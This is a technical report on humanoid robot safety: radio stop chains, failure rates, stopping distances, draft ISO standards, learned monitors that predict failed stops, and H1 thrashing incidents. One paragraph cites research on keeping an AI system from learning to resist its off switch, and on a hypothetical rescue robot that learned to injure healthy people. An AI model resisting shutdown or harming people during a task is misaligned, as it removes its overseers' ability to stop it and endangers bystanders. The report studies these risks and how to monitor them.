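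The humanoid cell's controller now sends the order by radio. The cell has no contactors, whereas a conventional cell would open two to disconnect the motors. The radio messages use PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers messages, checks them for corruption and treats a late message as a fault. The receiver can therefore detect a lost or damaged message, which allows a safety signal to cross an ordinary wireless network. The regular messages also work as a heartbeat, a repeated signal that shows the connection is still working.

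In the reaction stage, a program on the G1's own computer receives the stop order and tells Unitree's walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The program uses a standard industrial programming interface, so factory engineers can inspect and test it with familiar tools. But the computer is an ordinary Linux machine with no safety rating. The gap in safety rating therefore begins on the robot, and its hardest part is the handover from the receiving program to the balancing software.

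This arrangement also changes what happens when communication fails. Digit's external controller could not keep the robot standing after it lost the link. In the Siemens cell, the program that detects the failure runs on the robot, so it can still command the robot to stand.

### Failure rates with and without contactors

For comparison, Ding and colleagues use the Siemens reference circuit with two contactors, which has a calculated failure rate for every stage.

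| Stage | Reference circuit | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and button; engineers can calculate a rate but have not yet done so |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller; same position |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, onboard computer and balancing software; no rate exists |
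| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | None |

A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation. A second standard method, IEC 62061, gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about 9,200 years, mainly because it rates the contactors five times worse. Quoting the rate to three digits therefore overstates its precision, but both totals fall comfortably within the range for performance level e.

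Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a contactor because it wears out after a typical number of switching operations. Balancing software instead fails in situations it cannot handle, such as a slippery patch, a shove or a stop command that arrives at the wrong moment, so the robot can fall without any part having broken.

For this reason, Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour is a poor measure of instability and that success per attempt is a better one. They point to self-driving cars, where a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but still prove inadequate on the road.

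Collecting operating hours would not fill the gap soon. Running for *n* hours without a dangerous failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system's rate of such failures is below about 3/*n* per hour. Matching the contactors' figure would take about two billion hours without a failure of this kind. Even if the 65,000 hours that Agility reports were all free of dangerous failures, they would support only a rate below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to grade a, the lowest.

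### From a broken beam to standstill

The time between a person breaking a beam and the robot standing still determines how far away the light curtain has to be. Ding and colleagues split this time into six terms, some taken from data sheets or settings and some measured.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 ms | 10 ms |
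| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15 ms | 40 ms |
| Order crosses the radio link (measured) | 30 ms | 39 ms |
| Program on the robot receives it | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 365 ms | 1,120 ms |

The longest total is 1.12 seconds, which agrees with the worst case of 1.1 seconds given by Ding and colleagues. This total includes a radio delay of 39 milliseconds, the longest in the measured range. But the system treats a message as on time until its heartbeat limit of 192 milliseconds runs out, so an order could take almost that long without triggering a fault. With 192 milliseconds for the radio link, the total rises to 1.27 seconds. A safety calculation should use the 192-millisecond limit, which Ding and colleagues describe as the upper bound for the radio delay.

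The distance follows from the formula in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards:

*S = K·T + C*

*S* is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, *T* is the total stopping time and *K* is the assumed speed of an approaching person, 1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can pass through the curtain before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects *d* millimetres wide, *C* is 8(*d* − 14), which gives 0 millimetres for a resolution of 14 millimetres and 128 millimetres for a resolution of 30. The last column below uses 128 millimetres as an illustration.

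| Stopping time *T* | *K·T* | *S* with a 30 mm curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s (Ding and colleagues) | 1.76 m | 1.89 m |
| 1.12 s (measured radio delay) | 1.79 m | 1.92 m |
| 1.27 s (heartbeat limit) | 2.04 m | 2.16 m |

Using the heartbeat limit instead of the rounded 1.1 seconds moves the curtain out by about 28 centimetres, a considerable distance in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. All three distances are longer than the workspace's shorter side, so the curtain may have to stand well outside the workspace, or the robot may have to keep to the far end.

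The two steps on the robot account for about 80 per cent of the longest time. The earlier steps take at most 253 milliseconds, which accounts for about 40 centimetres of the distance. The remaining 1.6 metres or so depend on software with no certified stopping time, so the formula's result looks exact but is based mostly on a small set of measurements.

*K* also covers only the person's movement, but a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain at the same time. The Chinese standards recommend that humanoids go no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the robot could advance another 0.64 metres in 1.27 seconds, for a total of about 2.7 metres before adding *C*. Ding and colleagues calculate the robot's advance more cautiously. They assume full speed for the entire response time, which already includes the slowing, and then add the distance needed to slow down. This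 overestimate is sensible because nobody has measured the robot's stopping distance at different speeds.

The calculation assumes that the robot stays upright. Prather and Keller also sketch a zone in case it falls, as an example rather than a recommended rule. The zone's radius equals the robot's height, and its shape changes with the robot's direction of movement. For a humanoid of average height, this would add 1.63 metres, bringing the distance to about 4.3 metres. Prather and Keller also suggest that when a person comes near, the robot should adopt a pose from which it would fall away from that person if its power failed or someone pressed the emergency stop.

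### An order that arrives in mid-step

Much of the uncertainty in the stopping time comes from where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put it down in a suitable spot before it can stop, because its body is already moving towards where that foot was going to land.

Roboticists call that spot the capture point. In the simplest model, which treats the body as a single mass at a constant height *h*, the capture point lies a distance *v*√(*h/g*) ahead of the centre of mass, where *v* is the forward speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.7 metres, for example, the distance is about 13 centimetres at half a metre per second and 27 centimetres at one metre per second. The robot can come to rest without stepping if the capture point lies under a foot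 already on the ground, but it needs another step if the point lies further ahead.

Someone who presses the stop button may therefore see the robot take one more step, possibly toward them, and conclude that the button has failed. Prather and Keller also point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards, yet a humanoid may have to swing its arms or lean back to avoid falling, which could strike someone.

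Braking harder shortens a fixed arm's stopping distance, up to the limits of its mechanics, but a humanoid that brakes too hard can pass the point where its software can recover, so a stop meant to protect someone can cause a fall. The designer has to look for the quickest stop the robot can make without falling, which depends on its speed and the phase of its step. For the light curtain, Ding and colleagues advise using the stopping time from the worst phase, when one foot is in the air.

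A lower speed limit eases both problems because it brings the capture point closer and reduces the distance the robot covers while stopping. Ding and colleagues recommend it as an interim measure, along with limiting how often the robot is ordered to stop. Researchers have also trained monitors to predict whether a stop from the robot's present state would succeed, but these predictions are probabilities and don't provide a failure rate that can be certified.

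### Trials with a broken link

Ding and colleagues tested what the G1 does when it loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the link in four ways, by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the access point's wired connection and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all twelve trials, three for each method, the robot came to a stable, balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

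This result shows that a humanoid can respond to a lost link by standing still, which is especially useful to know after Agility's experience with an external controller. The times roughly match the budget, since the heartbeat limit plus the mechanical stop gives 0.49 to 1.19 seconds. The slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer than that sum. Ding and colleagues regard the times as matching, and the remaining steps in the chain could explain most of the difference, but the slowest trial is another reason not to use 1.1 seconds as the worst case.

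Twelve trials cannot show that falls are rare. If each trial is independent, a robot that falls in 22 per cent of its stops would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing twelve without a fall. The study plan called for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, or at least 10 if resources were short. More trials would be especially useful at the least favourable moment of the step, because a real link can fail at any point in the stride.

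Ding and colleagues leave several other measurements for a follow-up study: how the stopping distance grows with speed, how many lost radio messages the link can tolerate before the heartbeat limit runs out, and how reliably the cell works through repeated stops and resets. They also note that a stop during handling may leave the cube in an unknown position. So whoever restarts the cell has to look for the cube as well as check the robot.

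The most important missing number is probably the rate of false stops, because a humanoid risks falling every time it stops, even if there was no danger. If the robot stops *r* times an hour and falls in a fraction *p* of those stops, it falls *r·p* times an hour. A robot that stops once an hour and falls once in a thousand stops would therefore fall once per thousand hours, while performance level e allows fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Not every fall would hurt someone, especially in an enclosed cell, but the rates differ by a factor of ten thousand. Halving the number of false stops would halve the falls they cause, even if the balancing software stayed the same.

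The heartbeat limit directly affects this rate. The limit of 192 milliseconds is about five times the longest measured delay, which leaves a reasonable margin in a cell with a single access point. In a warehouse, the robot would have to switch between access points as it walked, and each switch can delay messages. The operator could then accept more false stops or raise the limit, but every additional 100 milliseconds would move the light curtain out by 16 centimetres.

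### Which Stop Category the standing robot belongs to

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to Stop Category 1, but leave the final classification open until someone verifies whether and when the motors lose power. The halt matches the first part of Category 1, since the motors stay powered while they bring the robot to a stop.

A Category 1 stop ends with a power cut, but Ding and colleagues define the safe state of their cell as standing with balance, which the G1 can do only with its motors powered. While the robot stands there, its stop meets the definition of Category 2, a controlled halt with the power left on.

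The label matters because ISO 13850 does not allow Category 2 for an emergency stop. The light curtain triggers a protective stop, which that rule does not cover, so a Category 2 halt may be acceptable there if the risk assessment supports it. The red button triggers the same halt, which does not meet the standard's requirements for an emergency stop as long as the power stays on. The reason for the rule applies here, because a person may press the button when the robot's software has made it swing an arm at someone, and the button then sends a request to the same onboard computer.

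One solution is to have the robot lower itself into a posture it can hold without power, and then disconnect the motors. That would be a genuine Category 1 stop. An independent safety controller could also cut the power after a fixed time, even if the balancing software had not responded to the stop command. The robot might then fall, but a fall into an empty cell is better than a humanoid that keeps moving and no longer responds to commands. Digit's onboard controller comes closer to this design because it is separate from the main control system and its stop ends with a power cut, though the robot still has to keep its balance until then.

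Until such a design exists for the G1, anyone who enters the cell after a stop is near a robot that only software keeps upright. Ding and colleagues advise treating a fault in that software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. Before picking up a dropped cube, a technician could have the robot sit down or secure it to a frame, and then isolate its power supply.

### A standard in draft

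No published safety standard covers robots that fall when their power is cut. According to the proposal ISO circulated for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in industrial environments. Prather and Keller found a partial exception in the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. Its scope could include legged machines, but it considers only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base.

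The draft of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This is close to a definition of machines that are not fail-passive. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, so it can apply to Digit, the G1 and four-legged robots such as Spot when they work in a factory.

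The draft covers only industrial environments. It excludes robots in homes and hospitals, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steers continuously by remote control, although such a robot could topple just as easily. The draft also omits the hazards of certain dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids.

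ISO is covering the robot itself in Part 1 and plans to develop a separate Part 2 later, on integrating the robot into a particular application. Many of the decisions in the Siemens cell, such as where to put the light curtain, would probably belong to Part 2.

In June 2026 ISO listed Part 1 as a committee draft under consultation, a stage at which its requirements can still change considerably. A year earlier, Serbia's standards institute, ISS, had listed it as a working draft in its catalogue entry *ISO/WD 25785-1*. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 9 January 2026 as the start of work on a European version.

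A finished standard will also need tests to refer to. In September 2025 Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids. They propose several, including pushing a standing robot, making it walk on uneven ground with a load, and destabilizing it to see how it falls and recovers. Testers could also check whether a robot falls in a chosen direction. Prather and Keller acknowledge that no set of tests could cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and they want regulators to let experience build up in the meantime rather than block the robots altogether.

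In July 2025 Automation World reported that the standard was expected to take up to four years, so it might not be published until 2029. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027, so its first customers may have to decide without the standard whether people can work beside the robot.

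## A learned monitor that decides when to stop

A person who presses a humanoid's stop button cannot tell whether the robot is in a position to stop safely, and may not have noticed the danger in time. *The “big red button” is too late* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) addresses the second problem. Other researchers had been looking for ways to keep an AI system from learning to resist its off switch. Arnold and Scheutz assume for the sake of argument that such a switch works, and ask how anyone would know when to use it. An operator who waits for harmful behaviour lets some of the harm happen, but acting sooner requires a way to detect the danger, which the button does not provide. They would therefore keep the button as "just one form of back-up".

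Their alternative is to test the robot repeatedly while it works. A separate layer of software, which they call an ethical core, copies the robot's control program from time to time and runs the copy in a simulation of the robot's surroundings, where it faces a situation with a clearly right response. In one of their examples, a rescue robot meant to report as many injured people as possible has learned to injure healthy ones. The copy would attack a simulated person, and the core would shut down the real robot. Once a small shutdown program was ready to take over the motors, the core would freeze the control program, and the shutdown program would bring the robot's body into a state in which it can be switched off.

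Arnold and Scheutz offer only a design, and they concede that passing the test would not guarantee good behaviour. Simulating every situation in which a robot might do wrong is also hard. Researchers have used simulation to test the much narrower question of whether a robot could stop safely at a given moment.

### Learning from simulated stops

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to answer that question for the Unitree G1, the same model as in the Siemens cell. Their robot has a fallback controller, a program that takes over when a person or monitor triggers a stop. It brings the robot to its minimum-risk condition, an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set posture. The monitor estimates the probability that this will work from the robot's present state *x*:

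*V(x)* = Pr(the robot reaches the stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way | the fallback controller takes over in state *x*)

The designer chooses a threshold *α*, and the monitor is meant to trigger a stop whenever its estimate of *V(x)* falls below *α*. This probability depends on both the robot and the fallback controller, so anyone who replaces the controller has to retrain the monitor.

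Sun and colleagues could not collect enough examples by stopping a real G1, because failed stops damage the robot and nobody can place it mid-movement at will. Instead, they recorded its states while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They then loaded these states into a simulator and started the fallback controller from each one. A state counted as safe if the robot reached the stance, and as unsafe if it fell or hit something. They collected 40 runs on the real robot and used 400 starting points for simulated runs.

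The network learns from these yes-or-no results. If nine out of ten stops from similar states succeed, the score that best fits the data is 0.9, so Sun and colleagues treat the output as a probability. This is correct only if safe and unsafe results count equally in training, but they weight the two differently because unsafe states are scarcer. If an unsafe result counts *w* times as much as a safe one, the best score for a true probability of success *p* is *p*/(*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)). With *w* = 3, a 90 per cent chance of success produces a score of 0.75. The score can still rank states by safety, but a designer cannot read the chance of a fall directly from it.

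### Sampling near the boundary

Each label requires a complete simulated stop, and most states add little to the training because the robot could obviously stop from them. Sun and colleagues therefore begin with three runs, sample states from them at even intervals and train a first monitor. In each later round, they add three runs and find the regions where the current monitor makes its largest errors on a fixed set of validation states. They sample the new runs densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere. The sparse samples keep the monitor from losing accuracy on ordinary walking.

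| Sampling in simulation | Labelled states | Runs | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the boundary | 7,339 | 54 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even, similar number of states | 7,212 | 30 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even, same number of runs | 12,564 | 54 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Concentrating the labelling on the boundary reduced it by about 42 per cent but made the monitor slightly less accurate. Its advantage over the 30-run monitor is harder to interpret, because the 30-run monitor also learned from fewer runs.

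Typically, the unsafe states arose when the robot was standing still and its upper body hit something, not when it lost its balance in mid-step. The collisions happened while the fallback controller, which had no information about the surroundings, was moving the arms into the set posture. The monitor therefore gave high danger scores while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low ones while it walked. So the experiments provide more evidence about arms hitting a conveyor than about the falls that make humanoids hard to stop.

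When Sun and colleagues sampled the simulated task evenly, between 28 and 30 per cent of states were unsafe, so pressing the button at a random moment would have caused a collision or fall nearly one time in three. A fallback controller that first withdrew the arms might prevent many of these collisions, and would do more good than a better forecast of them. For future work, Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery program that moves the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely.

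The researchers also tested the monitor after changing the simulated robot's physics. Altering the damping of the joints or the response of the motors made almost no difference. Raising the friction of the ground cut the share of unsafe states the monitor recognized from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. On a high-friction floor the feet cannot slip slightly as the robot brakes, so the body may tip over the edge of the foot, and the training data contained few falls of this kind. A new floor covering with more grip could therefore make the monitor miss more dangers even though the robot shows no fault.

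### What the threshold changes

Sun and colleagues measured in simulation how the threshold affects false stops and missed dangers, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. The last two columns apply their percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 independent checks, exactly one of which involves a real danger.

| Threshold | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly | False stops in 1,000 checks | Chance of missing the one danger |
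|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% | 379 | 0.6% |
| 0.49 | 78.56% | 98.44% | 214 | 1.6% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% | 117 | 3.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% | 64 | 6.0% |
| 0.55 | 96.82% | 89.14% | 32 | 10.9% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% | 11 | 18.5% |

Under the formula, a higher *α* makes the monitor more cautious, but in these results a lower one does, probably because the network's output measures danger. In Sun and colleagues' plot of a complete run, high scores mean "unsafe", so a setting of 0.47 would stop the robot whenever the score exceeds 0.47. An engineer who relied on the formula and chose 0.57 as the cautious setting would get the monitor that misses the most dangers.

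Moving the threshold by only 0.10 cuts the error rate on safe states from 38 per cent to about 1 per cent, which means many scores lie near the middle of the scale. A slight shift in the scores, perhaps from a recalibrated camera, could change the number of false stops considerably.

Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on the real G1, using five runs held out of training. It correctly classified 70.0 per cent of safe states and 94.1 per cent of unsafe ones. They describe this caution as desirable because a missed danger can destroy the robot, while a false stop only wastes time. But a monitor trained on evenly sampled states from the same number of runs reached 77.3 and 93.3 per cent. Boundary sampling was therefore less than one percentage point better on unsafe states and more than seven points worse on safe ones, although it needed about 40 per cent fewer labelled states. Comparing the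 two monitors at the same rate of false stops would show whether one is better or just set more cautiously.

"Real" here refers to the robot's recorded movements. The safe and unsafe labels came from replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts simulated stops from real postures. Sun and colleagues did not connect the monitor to the robot's stop function, which they leave for future work.

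### Rare dangers and repeated checks

The illustrative columns show why accuracy on a balanced test set can mislead. At a threshold of 0.47, the monitor almost certainly catches the one danger but raises 379 false alarms among the 999 safe checks, so about one alarm in 380 is genuine. At 0.57, there are 11 false alarms and about one alarm in 15 is genuine, but the monitor misses nearly one danger in five. With the real G1's percentages, the same example has 300 false alarms and a 6 per cent chance of missing the danger. False stops at any of these rates would constantly interrupt the robot's work, and a crew that sees mostly false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

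The calculation requires independent checks, such as one from each of 1,000 separate tasks, so it does not work for 1,000 successive readings from one robot. One run in Sun and colleagues' experiments has about 7,500 time steps, and the robot's posture hardly changes from one step to the next. If the monitor misclassifies a posture, it will probably do so again at the next few steps.

Suppose the monitor gives a wrong alarm at 1.14 per cent of the steps in such a run (the error rate at 0.57), which is about 86 steps. These could all fall within one reach towards the conveyor and cause a single false stop, or they could be spread over dozens of movements. The percentage of misclassified states therefore does not give the number of false stops per hour. Missed dangers are uncertain for the same reason. If the monitor does not recognize a posture as unsafe, it may miss the danger at every step,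 even if the danger lasts 50 steps. The five test runs likewise contain many states but only five separate attempts at the task.

A designer can filter out brief false alarms by stopping the robot only after an alarm has lasted for some time. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) proposed basing automatic emergency stops on how long a robot stays in a risky state or how often it enters one. They compare being in such a state to running a car engine above its rated speed, which becomes more worrying the longer it continues. The filter doesn't remove false alarms that persist, and it delays every genuine stop.

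### When an alarm comes too late to stop

The monitor assesses the robot's present state and does not forecast the next one. If it correctly predicts that a stop would fail, stopping at that moment is likely to cause the predicted collision, so the alarm needs to come while the chance of a safe stop is still high. A false alarm is harmless because it stops the robot in a state from which, according to the simulation, it can stop safely.

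If the danger grows gradually, as it may when a robot leans further and further over, the designer can set an alarm threshold that the robot crosses well before it loses the ability to stop. An arm moving into a gap in the conveyor may go from safe to unsafe within a few steps, too quickly for an early alarm. In that case, it would make more sense to check the planned movement before the arm enters the gap, or to respond to the alarm by withdrawing the arm.

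The forecast could also delay a stop. Sun and colleagues say it can help avoid starting the fallback controller too early. If someone pressed the button while the robot's hands were inside the conveyor, the robot could withdraw them before stopping. For an emergency stop, this would be hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, because the learned monitor could postpone a command that must override every other function. The withdrawal would have to be a fixed, tested part of the stop itself, with a time limit.

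### Does 99 per cent accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that recognizing more than 99 per cent of unsafe states "fundamentally satisfies" the risk reduction required by Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2. SILs grade the reliability of safety functions, much as performance levels do. SIL 2 has two numerical definitions.

The first applies to a safety function needed no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts off a chemical plant in an emergency. For this case Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands, which is probably where the 99 per cent comes from.

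Safety functions that are needed more often have a limit on dangerous failures per hour. For machinery, *IEC 62061*, a guide from the safety-controller maker Pilz, gives the SIL 2 range as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, or fewer than one dangerous failure every million hours. The humanoid belongs in this group because the danger in Sun and colleagues' task rose each time the robot picked up or put down the object.

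If the robot meets *n* separate dangers an hour and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of them, it misses *n·m* an hour. At the most cautious setting, *m* is 0.0062, so one danger an hour would lead to 6.2 × 10⁻³ misses an hour, about 6,200 times the upper limit for SIL 2. The monitor would stay below that limit only if dangers were more than 6,200 hours apart on average, which is over eight months of continuous operation. On the real G1, the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17, which would not meet even the SIL 2 limit for rarely needed functions.

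The hourly limit also covers only random hardware failures, not wrong classifications by a computer that is working properly. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that a SIL also requires enough tolerance of hardware faults, measures against systematic faults, competent and documented work, and collecting failure data during operation. Measuring a monitor's accuracy in a simulator does not meet these requirements.

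Three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the monitor were more cautious in a later paper. In it, Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but that a data-based method does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about failure rates or the share of faults detected. The evidence better supports this view. The monitor may be useful as an additional layer that slows the robot or warns its operator, while the light curtain and the distance from people continue to protect them.

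### Monitors for robots run by learned policies

Other monitors predict whether a robot will fail at its task. Researchers have developed many of them for robot arms run by learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images into movements. Task failure is only a rough substitute for danger, because a robot can drop a towel without hurting anyone or hit someone while completing its task. But these studies usually count false alarms per attempt at a task, which better accounts for a monitor checking repeatedly.

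*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) includes a simple way to limit false alarms. The developers collect a set of successful attempts by the robot and record the highest danger score in each. If they have 99 of these peaks and accept false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts, they set the threshold at the 95th-lowest peak. The peak of the next successful attempt under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. This limit applies to the whole attempt, however many times the monitor checks the robot.

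This technique, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms even if the score is useless, but a useless score will also miss most failures. The limit holds only if the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states. This may no longer be true after a robot moves to a different building.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful attempts. It scores how unusual the robot's situation looks and reacts when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold changes during the attempt, because a score that is normal while reaching for an object may be abnormal while folding a towel. They compared several kinds of score, and the best ones reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation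 and 74 per cent on real arms. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

Xu and colleagues tested monitors on real arms in unfamiliar conditions. They gave one robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and another, trained with white and grey towels, a green one. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful attempts in the new setting helped, but someone has to collect those attempts before the monitor becomes useful there.

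*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, also called SAFE, that reads the policy's own internal activity. It works with vision-language-action models, which are policies that also follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. The monitor learns from both successes and failures and uses a similar time-varying threshold. In simulation, on tasks left out of its training, it gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for familiar tasks. Each check takes less than a millisecond, so the monitor hardly slows the robot.

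Both monitors can warn before an attempt would normally end, but that may still be too late to prevent harm. FAIL-Detect raised one alarm as a part slipped from the gripper. Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each failure began and found that SAFE could sometimes warn before then. In other examples, SAFE reacted after the robot had frozen or dropped the object.

Newer monitors are more accurate, but they do not always raise the alarm earlier. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that its monitor caught 99 per cent of failures in one test, with 3 per cent false alarms, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks which objects the policy attends to and stops the robot only after a deviation has lasted three seconds. It caught 87 to 100 per cent of failures with 3 to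 5 per cent false stops, and the median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into the attempt. In one example, the stop kept the robot from handling the wrong object for another 15 seconds, but such a monitor is far too slow to keep an arm from hitting someone.

### Whether stopping is worth it

Even an accurate alarm can add more work than it saves. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the break-even point for a simulated arm that stops after an alarm, resets and tries again. They counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. One policy failed in about 14 per cent of its attempts, and a simple monitor that reacted to a lack of movement caught 88 per cent of those failures. It caught them on average at step 133 of 220, saving 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Each false stop added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the arm had to start over on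 a task it would have completed. One false stop therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures.

At that ratio the monitor was worth using only if it interrupted no more than 1 per cent of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.25 per cent. Even an ideal monitor that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested a monitor modelled on SAFE. They set it for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but on new tasks the rate was 26.5 per cent.

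All the failures in the simulations were attempts that ran out of time, and the calculation doesn't include injuries or broken equipment. If a missed failure could crush someone's hand, many more false stops would be acceptable. The method still applies, provided the designer adds the severity of possible harm to the calculation, along with the risk that the stop itself causes harm.

Restarting the simulation repeatedly from saved moments also showed when the robot could still have recovered. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures included a saved moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it simply carried on. A fixed manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, released any object it held and drew back, raised the number to 34. In half of those 34 failures, the last chance to recover had passed by step 64, long before the average alarm at step 133. The robot's response to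 an alarm can therefore matter as much as the monitor's accuracy, as it did with the humanoid whose arms hit the conveyor.

Monitors also lose accuracy when the robot's work changes. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms and switched the task and the policy version with no signal to the monitor. On its original task, a monitor with fixed settings scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 62 per cent of the time. After the switch this fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. Changing the alarm threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the scores.

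Their own monitor adjusts its final layer after every attempt, using only whether the robot succeeded, and reached 66 per cent after the switch. After each success, it also raises its threshold if there was a false alarm and lowers it slightly if there was none. With their settings, the overall false-alarm rate after *N* successful attempts is guaranteed to be within 21/*N* of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period, so many false alarms may still follow a change, and it does not limit missed failures.

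Continual adjustment makes the monitor hard to approve as a safety function, because the version an assessor tests is no longer the one running after the next attempt. One solution is to let the monitor add stops but never cancel or delay those from a fixed safety system. A bad update could then cause false stops, but it could not disable the light curtain or the stop button.

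## Runaway humanoids in a workshop and a restaurant

Monitors that predict a failed stop are still mostly research projects. In three widely shared videos from 2025 and 2026, people had to deal with a flailing humanoid by hand. Two show Unitree's adult-sized H1 robot hanging from a support during a test. The third shows a smaller robot dancing into a restaurant table in Cupertino, California. The evidence is mainly short clips, press reports and brief statements from the people involved, and the causes are less certain than what the footage shows.

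### The H1 on a stand, May 2025

In the first video, which spread in early May 2025, an H1 hangs from a support while two men stand nearby. The robot suddenly swings its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces the men back. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) reports that one of them eventually regained control by adjusting the structure that held the robot. The length of the episode is uncertain because the short clip may not show all of it.

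The H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives its joint torque as up to 360 newton-metres. At the end of a 0.8-metre leg, that torque would produce a force of about 450 newtons, roughly the robot's own weight.

The cause is unconfirmed. Ngo mentions preliminary reports of a coding error. A YouTube channel quoted by New Atlas suggested that the tether at the robot's head had upset its sense of balance, making it correct violently as if it were falling. New Atlas presents this and a program that did not run as expected only as possibilities, and had received no confirmation from Unitree.

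If the thrashing stopped when the man lowered the robot's feet to the floor, that would support the balance explanation, but Ngo does not describe the man's adjustment. Either way, the man had to approach the thrashing robot to stop it.

### The H1 of a robot-fighting team, July 2025

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights, posted a video of an H1 the team calls DeREK. Ngo's *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (2025) describes the robot thrashing while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. Ngo identifies Liv as the person heard asking what the others had run. If that is right, someone had started a program on the robot without Liv knowing which one.

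The accounts differ on some details. Fox News wrote that the incident happened in a factory in China and that the crane nearly collapsed. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes a lab test in which the crane did collapse and mentions no injuries. Liv asked viewers to share the video so that the team could pay for repairs, and Futurism said it was unclear whether the clip was a publicity stunt.

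Liv, who was there, attributed the event to human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy is a learned program that controls the arms, legs and trunk together. This explanation is more specific than anything known about the May event, but it does not establish that the May robot failed in the same way.

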